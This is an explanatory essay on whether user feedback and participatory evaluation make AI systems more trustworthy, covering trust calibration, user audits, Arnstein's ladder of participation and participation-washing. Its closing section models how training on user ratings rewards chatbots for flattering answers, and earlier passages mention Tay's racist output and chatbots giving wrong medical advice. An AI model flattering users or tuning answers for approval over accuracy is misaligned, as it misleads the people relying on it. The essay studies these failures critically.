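# Whether user feedback and participatory evaluation improve the trustworthiness of AI systems

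## What trustworthiness, user feedback and participation mean

User feedback and participatory evaluation are two ways to involve people without specialist training in assessing artificial intelligence (AI). User feedback is whatever people tell a developer about a system they have used, from clicking a thumbs-up icon to writing a complaint. In participatory evaluation, they also help choose what to test, carry out the tests or interpret the results. Advocates of both hope to make AI systems more trustworthy. People often confuse trustworthiness with trust, and the difference matters when judging whether these methods work.

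### Trust and trustworthiness

Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves reliance for a given use. It is a property of the system and the people who run it, whereas trust is a person's willingness to rely on the system. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See that later work on AI still builds on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Lee and See distinguish this attitude from the act of relying. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but still work by hand because there is no time to switch it on.

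Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. The possible matches and mismatches fit in a small table.

| | The person trusts the system | The person does not trust it |
|---|---|---|
| The system is good at the task | A driver follows a navigation app through a city that it maps accurately | A commuter ignores a correct traffic warning and sits in the jam |
| The system is bad at the task | A patient follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine | A customer sees a shop's chatbot invent a refund rule, and phones the shop instead |

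The driver and the customer have judged their systems correctly. The commuter and the patient have misjudged theirs, so the commuter loses a benefit and the patient may come to harm. Both mistakes are well documented in industry. Lee and See recount how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers, which undermined the potential gains from automation.

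People can easily trust a wrong medical answer. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) gave lay participants answers to real medical questions. Some answers came from doctors and others from a language model, whose answers four physicians had graded for accuracy. Participants were inclined to follow the model's low-accuracy answers, and rated them about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers. The model is now old, but the finding is about how readers judge answers.

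Seeing someone trust a good system at one moment does not show that their trust is calibrated, because they might trust every system. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) therefore describes trust as warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Researchers usually test this by making a tool better or worse and measuring whether people's reliance changes with it. A company that raises trust without changing the system does not help its users, and if the system is bad, it leads them to trust something they shouldn't.

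### Which qualities a user can see

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a standard list of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and warns that a system is only as trustworthy as the weakest of them. Lay users see only part of each characteristic.

| Quality | Rough meaning | What a lay user can observe directly |
|---|---|---|
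| Valid and reliable | Does its job, consistently | A wrong answer, if they know the right one; not the error rate |
| Safe | Does not endanger life, health, property or the environment | Harm to themselves, sometimes late |
| Secure and resilient | Withstands attacks and recovers from faults | Breakdowns; rarely an attack |
| Accountable and transparent | Information about the system is available, and someone answers for it | What the company discloses, and whether anyone replies to a complaint |
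| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how and why an output arose | Whether an explanation makes sense; not whether it is true |
| Privacy-enhanced | Protects personal information | Notices and settings; not what happens to the data |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Does not discriminate | Their own treatment; not other people's |

Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, explain that people do not observe a system's actual trustworthiness but infer it from cues, such as an output, a published accuracy figure or a company's logo. The inference is accurate only if the cues are relevant and available, and if the person notices them and weighs them correctly. Some relevant cues, such as the quality of the training data, may never be available to users.

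Their example of a skin-cancer classifier shows how this affects fairness. Suppose the classifier is right 95% of the time on light skin and 80% of the time on dark skin. Dark-skinned users get a worse system, but no user can see the gap from their own results. The example also shows why trustworthiness always depends on the use and the user. A novice may have good reason to rely on a tool that is right 85% of the time, while an expert who does better alone may not.

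No neutral authority decides what belongs on the list. Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and concluded that trustworthiness is a contested concept, shaped by whoever has the power to define it. NIST, for example, is revising the parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), partly because the White House, in a plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change.

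### What users can do, and what reaches the developer

The least demanding role for a user is to rate a single answer with a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. The rating itself conveys very little, but the developer may also receive the conversation. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user of its chatbot, Claude, presses one of the thumbs, the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and detaches the user's ID before using it. OpenAI may train on a rated ChatGPT conversation even if the user has otherwise opted out of training, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. The developer can therefore see what the user saw, but not which sentence pleased or displeased them, or whether they had checked any of it.

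Most people who give feedback do so by rating. In *Constraining Participation*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023. The sample was young and unusually interested in AI. 76% of respondents had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, and 29% had written something in the feedback text box.

Comparing two answers takes more effort than rating one, since the user has to read both. The developer learns which answer the user preferred for the same question. This avoids one weakness of ratings, that some people give approval more freely than others, but a bad answer can still win if the other is worse. LMArena, a public website, turns visitors' votes between models into a ranking. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that LMArena's purpose is to compare models, and a ranking gives a developer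 little detail about what to fix.

An individual report is a user's account of a specific problem with a specific system, and its contents depend on the system. Dai and colleagues suggest that a report about a chatbot include the transcript and a note in the user's own words. They suggest the machine's draft and the clinician's edits for a tool that writes up doctors' appointments, and the applicant's demographic details and the claim of discrimination for a bank's loan algorithm. The developer learns what went wrong, for whom and in what circumstances, but hears only one side. Sometimes it learns this second-hand, because a hospital or a charity collects the reports.

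In a user audit, a group of people tests a system for a fault they suspect it has. If they suspect that a chatbot gives worse legal advice in Polish than in English, for example, they try many questions in both languages and record the results. The developer then receives a set of related cases. A careful audit includes the cases in which nothing went wrong, which complaints never do. Without those cases, nobody can estimate how often the fault occurs.

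The most demanding role is helping to set standards, which means deciding which errors count, how many are too many, and whether the system should do the job at all. This gives the developer a criterion, whereas users who only rate answers apply one that someone else has chosen. Cooper and Zafiroglu note that the checkboxes in ChatGPT's feedback window followed an existing formula among AI researchers, "helpful, honest, and harmless". A user could tick "not helpful" but had no box for saying that a chatbot should not answer medical questions. Audits and decisions about standards are participatory evaluation in the full sense, but a thumbs-down on its own is not.

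### One complaint, step by step

Suppose a woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and the answer is yes, with no warning. The combination can cause serious bleeding. Her experience protects the next person only if every step of the feedback loop is completed: she notices the problem and reports it, someone combines her report with others, the developer changes the system and retests it, and she gets a reply to her report.

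Users may not complain about a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Shekar's participants did not recognise the inaccurate answers as inaccurate, so they had no reason to object. Checking also takes work, and users may skip it. In *Feedback by Design*, Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 chatbot users about what keeps them from giving good feedback, and several admitted that under time pressure they skim an answer or copy it unread. Harm can also appear later. If the woman starts to bleed a week after the chat, she may never connect the two.

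If she does notice, she may well not report it. Sharma and colleagues cite a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations of which 3.89% contained any feedback, some of it no more than "wrong". Many of the other conversations presumably gave no cause for complaint, so the figure overstates how often users leave problems unreported. Under-reporting is easier to measure in drug safety, where investigators can count harms independently. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that put under-reporting of side effects as high as 94%. In Canada, the national monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Health professionals under-report too, although they have training and an official channel. Chatbot users may not know that a channel exists. Among the 78 people in Cooper and Zafiroglu's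 survey who had not used the feedback features, the most common reason was that they were unaware of them.

Losses at successive steps multiply. In a hypothetical case where one person in three notices a dangerous answer and one in 25 of those who notice reports it, the developer hears about one case in 75.

A report may be received and still be useless. Sharma's interviewees often knew that an answer was wrong but could not explain why. A bare thumbs-down on the ibuprofen answer does not show whether the woman disliked the advice or the tone. And as Dai and colleagues stress, one bad experience does not by itself establish a fault in the system. Someone has to connect her report with another about naproxen, a similar painkiller, and a third about a different blood thinner. If the three are simply mixed in with other reports of unhelpful answers, no one will see the pattern. Removing the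 user's identity protects her privacy, but presumably also makes it harder to ask her which medicine she meant.

Next the company has to decide to fix this fault before others and find a remedy, perhaps new training examples or a standing instruction to the model. A narrow remedy can correct the answer about ibuprofen but leave a similar error in the answer about naproxen.

Re-testing the repaired system can also mislead if the developer does it without users. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes a randomised study in which 1,298 people worked through ten medical scenarios, some with the help of a language model and some, the control group, with any source they liked. The models identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. The models were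 GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, all since superseded, so the figures may differ today, but a model's score can still differ from its users' results. A developer who types the warfarin question into the repaired system and gets the right answer has not yet shown that a worried person with a sore back, who may forget to mention the warfarin, will get it too.

The last step is to reply to the woman, because otherwise she still has the old advice, however good the new version is. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, 11.2% of the 152 people who had sent written feedback had received any follow-up.

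### Where the two traditions come from

Participatory design began in Scandinavia in the early 1970s, when computers were entering workplaces. *Frameworks, Methods and Shared Tasks*, Magana Arango and Shilton's review of 95 participatory AI projects, traces it to trade unions and researchers who worked with them. They wanted to democratise workplace technology and give workers power over systems that would otherwise be imposed on them. They also made the practical argument that conventional design methods overlooked workers' tacit knowledge of their jobs. In "cooperative prototyping", designers and workers built trial versions together and learned from each other. Participatory design has therefore always been concerned with who decides as well as how well the product works. Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation also concerns who decides, and places citizen control at the top.

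Human-in-the-loop machine learning began with researchers who wanted models to perform better and treated people as a source of corrections. In the interactive systems that Sharma and colleagues describe, users label examples, correct mistakes and change how much weight an example carries, and the model adjusts as they go. Users can do this without having any say over what the system is for.

Its best-known descendant is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that turned raw language models into assistants. A model produces two answers to the same question and a person picks the better one. Over many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts what people would pick. In the usual version the scores translate into a probability:

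P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that a person is equally likely to prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to about 73%. When a person picks the lower-scoring answer, training adjusts both scores so that the model gives that choice a higher probability. Once the predictions are good enough, developers use the reward model in place of people. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Most of the human choices come from paid raters, but developers can also use feedback from the public. Cooper and Zafiroglu report that OpenAI used ChatGPT users' flags on false answers, together with other comparison data, to train reward models that made GPT-4 less likely than its predecessor to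 make things up. However, the score predicts approval, so it tracks accuracy only as far as the people who supplied the judgements could tell right answers from wrong ones.

Whether user feedback makes a system more trustworthy is a separate question from whether it makes people's beliefs about the system more accurate, and the answers can differ. If a company corrects the chatbot's answer about warfarin and ibuprofen without telling anyone, the system has improved but the woman's opinion of it is out of date. If the company instead adds a feedback button and never reads the responses, users may trust the chatbot more even though it still gives the wrong answer.

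## The case for giving users a role in evaluation

Advocates of user involvement argue that users know things about a system that its developers need to learn. They also argue that people affected by a system's decisions have a right to help set the standards for judging it. *Experimental Publics* found both ideas in 28 interviews with people involved in red-teaming, or trying to make an AI system misbehave to find its weaknesses. Interviewees usually saw public feedback either as a tool for improving systems, which the study calls instrumental, or as an essential part of public oversight, which it calls deliberative. Many advocates make both arguments, but the two rest on different premises, so evidence against one may not weaken the other.

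### The argument from knowledge

The argument from knowledge runs as follows:

1. Developers and professional auditors cannot foresee every use of a system or every setting in which people will use it.
2. Some failures arise only in particular settings, or look like failures only to people who know those settings.
3. Users know their own settings, from their work, language, religion or experience of discrimination.
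4. Therefore, users will meet and recognise failures that central testing misses.

Shen, DeVos and colleagues give the fullest defence of this argument in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (2021). They use the title phrase for the ways ordinary users detect, investigate and make sense of a system's harmful behaviour during everyday use. To support the first two premises, they cite a product team that spent months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Other failures arise only once the public starts using a system. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from its conversations on Twitter, and within 24 hours users had led it to produce racist and misogynistic messages.

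According to Shen and colleagues, hiring a crowd of testers does not fully solve the problem, because paid crowdworkers carry out tasks someone else designed and may not resemble the system's users. An essay from the Social Science Research Council states the third premise more strongly, arguing that closeness to a harm is itself a form of expertise and that the people closest to it can identify it first.

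### Three everyday audits

In September 2020 the researcher Colin Madland noticed that Zoom was failing to recognise a Black colleague's face, and posted a picture of the two of them on Twitter. Twitter's software cropped large pictures to the part it predicted people would look at, and the preview showed only Madland, who has lighter skin. He flipped the picture left to right and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. Someone suggested that this was because McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, so a user swapped the ties, and McConnell appeared again. Others varied the background, the contrast and the number of people, or tried cartoon characters and dogs.

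Twitter had said it tested the feature for bias before using it. After wide press coverage, the company announced it would rely less on machine learning for cropping and give users more control. The tie swap was a proper controlled test because it changed only one thing. But people chose their own pictures and spread the striking results, so no one could tell from the thread how often the software favoured lighter faces.

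The second case concerns Yelp, a review site that averages only the reviews its software classifies as authentic. From about 2011, small business owners noticed that good reviews disappeared from their pages after they turned down a call from Yelp's advertising sales team. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums and watched what happened to reviews after further calls. Some users suggested instead that the filter was removing reviews from people who looked fake because they had no profile picture or had written very little. According to Shen and colleagues, the dispute led to almost 700 lawsuits. All of them failed, and nobody ever proved the alleged bias.

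Booking.com guests who gave the lowest mark to every aspect of their stay found that the site calculated their overall score as 2.5 out of 10. They couldn't talk to each other on the site, so they tested different combinations of marks individually and warned other travellers in their reviews. A researcher who had noticed the problem while using the site as a customer later confirmed it with a formal audit. The case got little publicity, but Booking.com eventually lowered the minimum score to 1 and let guests set the overall score themselves. Shen and colleagues think the users' audit probably contributed to these changes.

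The argument from knowledge depends heavily on what users can see, as Booking.com and Yelp illustrate. A hotel guest on Booking.com knew both the marks they had given and the resulting score, so a few attempts were enough to expose the scoring rule. A restaurant owner on Yelp could see that a review had gone but not why, and could not compare fair samples of advertisers and non-advertisers. Owners knew their businesses far better than Yelp did, but that knowledge did not settle the question. The number of people who complain is also a poor guide to whether they are right, since the unproven suspicion about Yelp attracted far more attention than the proven one about Booking.com.

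Shen and colleagues found their 15 cases by starting from famous ones and searching news and social media, so the collection shows that users can find hidden failures but not how often they do. It mostly leaves out audits that nobody joined. It does include one that began in January 2019, when a Twitter user pointed out that the same cropping software had cut off the heads of two women in a picture and kept those of two men, but few people took it up and Twitter changed nothing. Several of the people who started these audits were also far from ordinary users. Joy Buolamwini, for example, found that face-analysis software could not detect her unless she wore a white mask, and her training as a researcher allowed her to run a formal study of such products.

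### Whether lay people make the science worse

Megan Price directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit that applies statistics to human rights abuses. In HRDAG's *The Data are Clear* (2025), she writes that many scientists and developers believe it is ethically right to involve affected communities but fear that it would degrade the science. Matias and Price (2025) address this concern in *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*.

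HRDAG's *New Research Shows Community Engagement Improves the Validity and Reliability* (2025) illustrates five parts of an evaluation that the public can improve. The clearest is measurement. A hospital might judge an AI tool by whether it lowers the cost of care, because cost is easy to track. But costs also fall when patients stop seeing a doctor or miss a screening test, and patients and nurses may notice this before an analyst does. The public can also help with explanation (working out why a system behaves as it does), inference (drawing sound conclusions from biased data) and interpretation (saying what the findings mean for the people concerned). The fifth part, equipoise, means that parties who disagree or are unsure commit to a shared test and accept its outcome. Without it, the losing side can dismiss the evaluation.

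Price's main example comes from Chicago, where the police department published only summaries of citizens' complaints until 2020. That year, a federal judge ordered the release of the complaints' text after the Invisible Institute, a journalism organisation, sued. Hundreds of volunteers met in reading groups and sorted complaints by hand. Two data scientists trained a machine learning model on the volunteers' categories and used it to sort the rest. The results showed that the department had often played down what people reported. For instance, complaints that volunteers classed as sexual assault or rape appeared in the official summaries as improper searches. The volunteers also noticed many complaints that police had ignored missing-person reports, and this led to an investigation that won a Pulitzer Prize.

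Matias and Price address the worries that such work is subjective, unreliable and impractical, and that its results do not generalise. They draw on the record of participatory science in other fields and on their own cases. The Chicago project answers the worry about subjectivity well. The volunteers made judgements, but so did the officials who wrote the summaries, and the officials had an interest in the result. The project also partly answers the worry about generality, because the model applied the volunteers' categories to complaints they had never read. However, the model would also have repeated any mistakes the volunteers shared, so this answer depends on how well their labels were checked.

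The Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores families in Pennsylvania for the child welfare system, is more directly relevant to generality. According to a summary of *How public involvement can improve the science of AI*, HRDAG and the American Civil Liberties Union reanalysed the tool and found that its rankings were biased against Black families. The original evaluation had missed this because it relied on a measure called AUC. AUC is the probability that the tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen family that turns out to have the predicted problem than to a randomly chosen family that does not.

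A good AUC can hide a serious bias. Suppose one in ten of the pairs used to calculate the AUC compares a white family with the problem to a Black family without it, and the tool ranks only half of those pairs correctly. If it ranks 90% of all other pairs correctly, the overall AUC is still a respectable 0.86 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5). Such a flaw affects everyone in the group, so finding it produces general knowledge, even if the search began with particular families' grievances.

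According to the summary, debriefing a community during a study can make the results more reliable, because researchers can learn that a platform changed its software partway through. Such a change could spoil the result if it went unnoticed.

The article is a perspective piece, and its authors chose the cases, several of them from their own work. None compares an evaluation that involved the public with an otherwise identical one that did not. The Chicago volunteers helped build a measuring tool, and they exposed a fault in police records rather than in an AI system. In Allegheny, professional analysts played a leading role. Price's conclusion that "the data are clear" is therefore too strong, although the cases refute the claim that lay involvement always makes the science worse.

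### The argument from rights

The argument from rights does not depend on users finding anything:

1. People have a right to take part in decisions that seriously affect their lives.
2. To evaluate a system, someone must decide which outcomes count as good and which errors matter most, and these choices seriously affect the people subject to the system.
3. Expertise in building or testing systems does not settle such choices.
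4. Therefore, people affected by a system have a right to a say in how to judge it, whether or not their involvement improves its measured performance.

*Black box no more*, a review of AI governance frameworks for medical imaging, calls such participation a core human right. Other papers focus on power. *Building models, building capacity*, on machine learning for HIV prevention, reports that many scholars want public participation to support communities' self-determination, beyond any benefit to design. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) says that people subject to a public body's decisions could use participation to contest a system and imagine alternatives.

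An example shows why the second and third premises are plausible. Software that checks 10,000 benefit claims for fraud might have two settings. The strict setting wrongly stops payments to 50 honest claimants and misses 40 fraudulent claims. The lenient one wrongly stops payments to 10 honest claimants and misses 100 fraudulent claims. The strict setting is more accurate, with 90 errors against 110 (99.1% against 98.9%). But a claimant who cannot pay the rent may reasonably think that one wrongful stop is worse than several missed frauds. More testing cannot settle which setting is better, because both sides already agree on the error counts. *Artificial intelligence and medical research databases* similarly argues that the committees that decide who may use patients' data are supposed to serve the public benefit, and that working out what that is takes broad public deliberation.

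The old objection is that ordinary people know too little to take part. *Experimental Publics* traces it to the American journalist Walter Lippmann, who argued in the 1920s that no citizen could follow every public question well enough to have an opinion worth expressing, and preferred government by experts. The philosopher John Dewey replied that most people need only be able to judge how the experts' findings bear on their common concerns, not to carry out the investigations themselves. In the benefits example, claimants can weigh 40 more wrongful stops against 60 fewer missed frauds without knowing how the software works.

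Dewey's reply is weaker when the trade-off is hard to state or nobody has measured it. The first premise also has more force for a benefits office's software, which claimants cannot opt out of, than for a film recommender, which people can stop using if they dislike it.

### Where the two arguments part

The argument from rights can hold even when the argument from knowledge does not. The benefits claimants in the example have told the agency nothing new about its software, and their preferred setting makes it less accurate, but they still have a claim to a say. Conversely, a company that pays testers from many communities to look for faults may gain all the knowledge it wants without giving anyone power over the product.

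The two arguments can also favour different people. The loan officers who use a bank's loan software every day may know most about its mistakes. Rejected applicants have the stronger claim to a say, although they may never learn why they were rejected. *Who should I involve in my research and why?*, a paper on health research, concludes that researchers who want to learn something should involve whoever has the most relevant experience, but that decisions about public money need members of the general public, and patients cannot stand in for them.

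### Who counts as the public

The computer scientist Jessica Dai (2026) tries to join the two arguments in *Who is the public?*, written after a small conference on public feedback that Dai ran in Berkeley in August. Dai's first premise is that the public has important things to say about its experiences with AI, but decision makers do not usually listen. The second is that evaluations, like aggregated information in general, are useful because they can influence consequential decisions. Dai concludes that evaluations made from public feedback can help narrow the gap between those who control AI development and everyone else. The same concern about concentrated power motivates the proposal by Dai and colleagues to pool individual reports from the public.

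The corollary needs one more assumption, because decision makers who ignore what the public says could also ignore an evaluation based on it. Dai presumably hopes that a documented pattern is harder to dismiss than a single complaint. That is plausible, but it depends on who receives the evidence and what they stand to lose.

Dai also admits that the first proposition leaves unclear who "the public" is, and considers three answers. If the public means users, researchers can study real conversations or posts on a forum such as Reddit's r/ChatGPT. These sources show people using AI for their own purposes, but they usually don't show why people asked or what happened afterwards. They also leave out people who are affected by AI but don't use it.

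When researchers consult the public through studies or polls, they can choose whom to ask and what to ask them, but the setting is less natural. Dai notes that a typical academic study offers up to $10 an hour, which is below the minimum wage in 30 American states, and that nobody at the conference was sure how this affects who takes part. Polls give only a coarse picture, and their results can depend on which group is asked. One speaker showed results in which AI experts and users of Claude were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. A company that consults only its users may therefore get more favourable answers than it would from the country as a whole.

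The third answer is anyone who wants to report a problem. These people raise their own concerns instead of answering questions a researcher has framed. This suits the argument from knowledge, which is about failures that nobody thought to ask about. It suits the argument from rights less well, because everyone has an equal right to a say, but people with time, confidence and a good internet connection will presumably report more than others. *Experimental Publics* concludes from its interviews that there is no single public interest to measure a system against, only many publics with different concerns.

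### What each argument has to show

Neither argument, as it stands, establishes that involving users makes a system more trustworthy. The argument from knowledge ends with users finding failures, which is only the first step of the feedback loop. To reach greater trustworthiness, three further claims must hold:

- Non-specialist users find serious failures that competent professional testing misses, and find enough of them to justify the work of sorting out false alarms.
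- Someone can turn their reports into sound evidence, so that a real fault like Booking.com's stands out from a suspicion like the one about Yelp.
- Developers act on that evidence, and the changes make the system better without causing equally serious faults elsewhere.

The argument from rights ends with people having a say. That may be what justice requires, but a benefits office could hold a hearing, thank everyone and carry on as before, and its software would deserve no more reliance than it did. Here the claims are different:

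- Participants can change the standards or stop the system, and they join early enough to do so. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) objects that participation typically starts after others have defined the problem and the criteria for success.
- The people who take part reflect the range of people affected, including those who never use the system.
- The people who run the system become more accountable as a result, or the system comes to serve the affected people better by standards they have helped to set.

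A satisfaction survey cannot test any of these claims. *Co-research in the development of AI and digital health tools*, a review of participatory projects in cancer care, found that most studies measured things like usability and acceptability, and few checked whether participation had made the tools fairer or anyone more accountable.

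## The case for doubting that it helps

Sceptics doubt that users' views lead to better systems, even when developers collect them carefully. Magana Arango and Shilton call the relationship between participation and trustworthiness "complex and unproven". One reason for doubt is that developers can listen to users and then ignore them. Another is that ratings measure how much an answer pleases people, which is different from how good it is. A third is that many answers are too hard for a lay person to check. These problems are largely independent, so giving users more power would not make them better at judging answers, and developers could still ignore users who judged well.

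### Participation without power

Sherry Arnstein had been the chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a US government programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. In *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), she argued that taking part is an "empty ritual" unless it gives people real power over the outcome. Her ladder has eight rungs, each giving people more say than the one below. The table applies the ladder to the previous section's benefits office, which uses software to check claims for fraud.

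| Rung | What people get | What the benefits office might do |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | They run the programme | A claimants' organisation owns the software and decides whether to use it |
| 7. Delegated power | They have the dominant say | Claimants hold most of the seats on the board that sets the software's strictness |
| 6. Partnership | They share decisions under rules that neither side can change alone | The office and a claimants' union must agree on any new setting |
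| 5. Placation | They advise, and others decide | Two claimants join a panel of twelve, where officials can outvote them |
| 4. Consultation | They give opinions, with no assurance that anyone will act on them | The office sends claimants a survey |
| 3. Informing | They receive information | The office publishes a report on how the software works |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat them as the problem | Claimants who complain get a course on filling in forms |
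| 1. Manipulation | They lend their names to a decision already made | Hand-picked claimants sign a letter supporting software they have never seen |

Arnstein called the bottom two rungs of her ladder non-participation, the next three tokenism and the top three citizen power. She based the low rungs on real cases. A Pennsylvania father took his seriously ill baby to a hospital, where a doctor told him to go home and feed the baby sugar water. The baby died that afternoon. When the father complained to the local anti-poverty agency, its board invited him to childcare sessions and did not investigate the hospital. In New Haven, officials told 300 residents that their meeting was an example of "participation in planning", then asked for a show of hands on whether they wanted a health clinic.

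Residents of Philadelphia did better by threatening to campaign against the city's funding application. They won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and the right to hold up any plan until the city had negotiated with them. But Arnstein counted only about 15 of the first 75 Model Cities that shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because angry residents had demanded it.

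Most participation in AI is on the middle rungs of the ladder. Corbett, Denton and Erete (2023), in *Power and Public Participation in AI*, used the ladder to analyse recent research and found that most projects informed or consulted people without sharing control. *The urban right to AI* (2026) places user surveys, one-off consultations and transparency reports in the same part of the ladder. A thumbs-down button belongs there too, since the company decides what to do with each click. *Going public* (2023), an interview study of commercial AI labs, found that the labs' piecemeal efforts gave participants no power to make decisions. *To be truly participative, stakeholder involvement should follow an AI system's entire lifecycle*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, points out that even a project that involves people closely may stop doing so at launch. If it does, only the system's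 owners decide how it continues to change.

In some projects, participants do have control. *Power to the People?* (Birhane, Isaac and colleagues, 2022) describes how Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days, enough to build tools such as speech recognition. They then refused to share the recordings with companies, because they wanted Māori people to build any such tools and benefit from them. In the Masakhane project, more than 400 people from over 20 countries organised themselves to work on machine translation for African languages, and voted on the agendas of their meetings. Both groups had power because they produced the data themselves, whereas users of a company's chatbot have no comparable power over the chatbot.

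Inviting people to participate without giving them any power may be worse than useless. In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warn of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the appearance of involvement to make its decisions look legitimate. They note that where cities require public workshops before approving a building project, experts can hold the workshop and disregard what people say. Birhane and colleagues describe how British colonial governments in Africa in the 1920s ruled through local chiefs, which made their rule look like participation. If a company creates a similar appearance of participation around an AI system, the public may trust the system more even though it is no more trustworthy.

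Sloane and colleagues also argue that participation conflicts with the way AI companies make money. A company that holds a workshop at one hospital learns what the staff and patients there need. It wants to sell the same product to a hundred other hospitals at little extra cost, but each new workshop would cost as much as the first. So it has a reason to hold one workshop and advertise the product everywhere as designed with patients.

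*Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (Pandey and Saxena, 2026), a study of 22 documents about three American cases, suggests that public agencies can lose the most important objections even when officials act in good faith. Pandey and Saxena argue that agencies have to document participation, and so keep what fits on a form, such as attendance figures and suggestions for improvement, but not demands to abandon the system.

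The first case is the Allegheny child welfare tool. The county said it had sought the community's views at various meetings, including six about the project. The participants named in its records were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a judge. No document listed families scored by the tool among the participants, and none recorded the objection that the tool treats poverty as a sign of bad parenting.

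The Detroit police acquired facial recognition in 2017 without asking the public or the city council. At a council meeting in 2020, the activist Tawana Petty objected that the city was using racially biased technology on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. The police kept the technology, and one councillor explained his vote by saying that victims of crime wanted every possible tool. A 2021 law requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police adopt new surveillance technology, but it exempts "exigent circumstances", which the police define.

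By law, Oakland's city council may approve surveillance technology only after considering the advice of a privacy commission and finding that the benefits outweigh the costs. But plaintiffs in a later lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney's office of withholding documents from the commission. Its nine volunteers had no full-time staff to track down documents.

Pandey and Saxena's method suits their claim about records, but it cannot rule out that someone changed the software after an unrecorded remark. They also chose their three cases to illustrate their theory in different ways, so the cases cannot show how often objections disappear.

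The best reply is that consultation can expose problems even when it transfers no power. Arnstein gives an example from Denver, where planners assumed that poor residents who shopped at expensive local stores needed lessons in how to spend their money. The residents had no veto, but they explained that the storekeepers gave credit and advice and were often the only people nearby who would cash a welfare cheque. Planners and residents then agreed to set up credit services instead of lessons.

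The Denver planners had no reason to resist, because the new plan served their aim better. Similarly, a chatbot company presumably wants to know if its chatbot gives dangerous advice about warfarin, since a death would be terrible for its patients and its business. It has less reason to welcome the opinion that the chatbot should not answer medical questions at all. The first doubt is therefore much stronger for objections that would take money or control away from the owner than for reports of ordinary faults. It also weakens the argument from rights more than the argument from knowledge.

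Nor does power guarantee quality. A board run by claimants could still choose bad software.

### Approval is not quality

Suppose a company does act on what users tell it, and what they tell it is mostly ratings. A simple model shows what can go wrong:

R = aQ + bF

R is the user's rating of an answer. Q is the quality the user can see, and F is how agreeable the answer feels, both on a scale from 0 to 10. The weights a and b determine how much Q and F count towards the rating.

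Suppose a user wants to put her savings into a friend's restaurant and asks a chatbot about the plan. She cares more about quality (a = 0.6) than about being agreed with (b = 0.4). One answer correctly points out that the restaurant would have to be full every night to break even. The other praises her courage and offers thin marketing advice.

| Answer | Q | F | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but unwelcome | 8 | 2 | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 |
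| Flattering but weaker | 5 | 9 | 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 9 = 6.6 |

The flattering answer gets the higher rating, even though she can see that it is worse. It is three points lower on quality, which lowers its rating by 1.8 points, but seven points higher on agreeableness, which raises its rating by 2.8. If the weights add up to 1, the two answers tie when b, the weight on agreeableness, is 0.3, and the flattering answer is rated higher whenever b is above that.

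If the company trains its chatbot on such ratings, the reward model learns to predict R, because the ratings don't give Q and F separately. As before, a one-point lead gives the flattering answer about a 73% chance of being preferred, so training makes such answers more common. This happens even if the chatbot has no intention to flatter and the user doesn't want flattery, as long as agreeable answers tend to score higher.

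When some users rate harshly and others generously for unrelated reasons, collecting more ratings tends to cancel out their differences, but it does not remove a preference for answers that agree with the user if most users share it. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that when shared working conditions bias paid raters in the same direction, checking whether they agree with one another will not reveal the bias.

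There is evidence that F affects real ratings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports two experiments, one with hypothetical situations and one with live conversations, in which participants rated the quality of sycophantic answers about 9% higher than other answers. This effect is modest, and b may well be much smaller than 0.4. But a small b is enough to decide between two answers that look equally good, as answers often do to a user who cannot check them.

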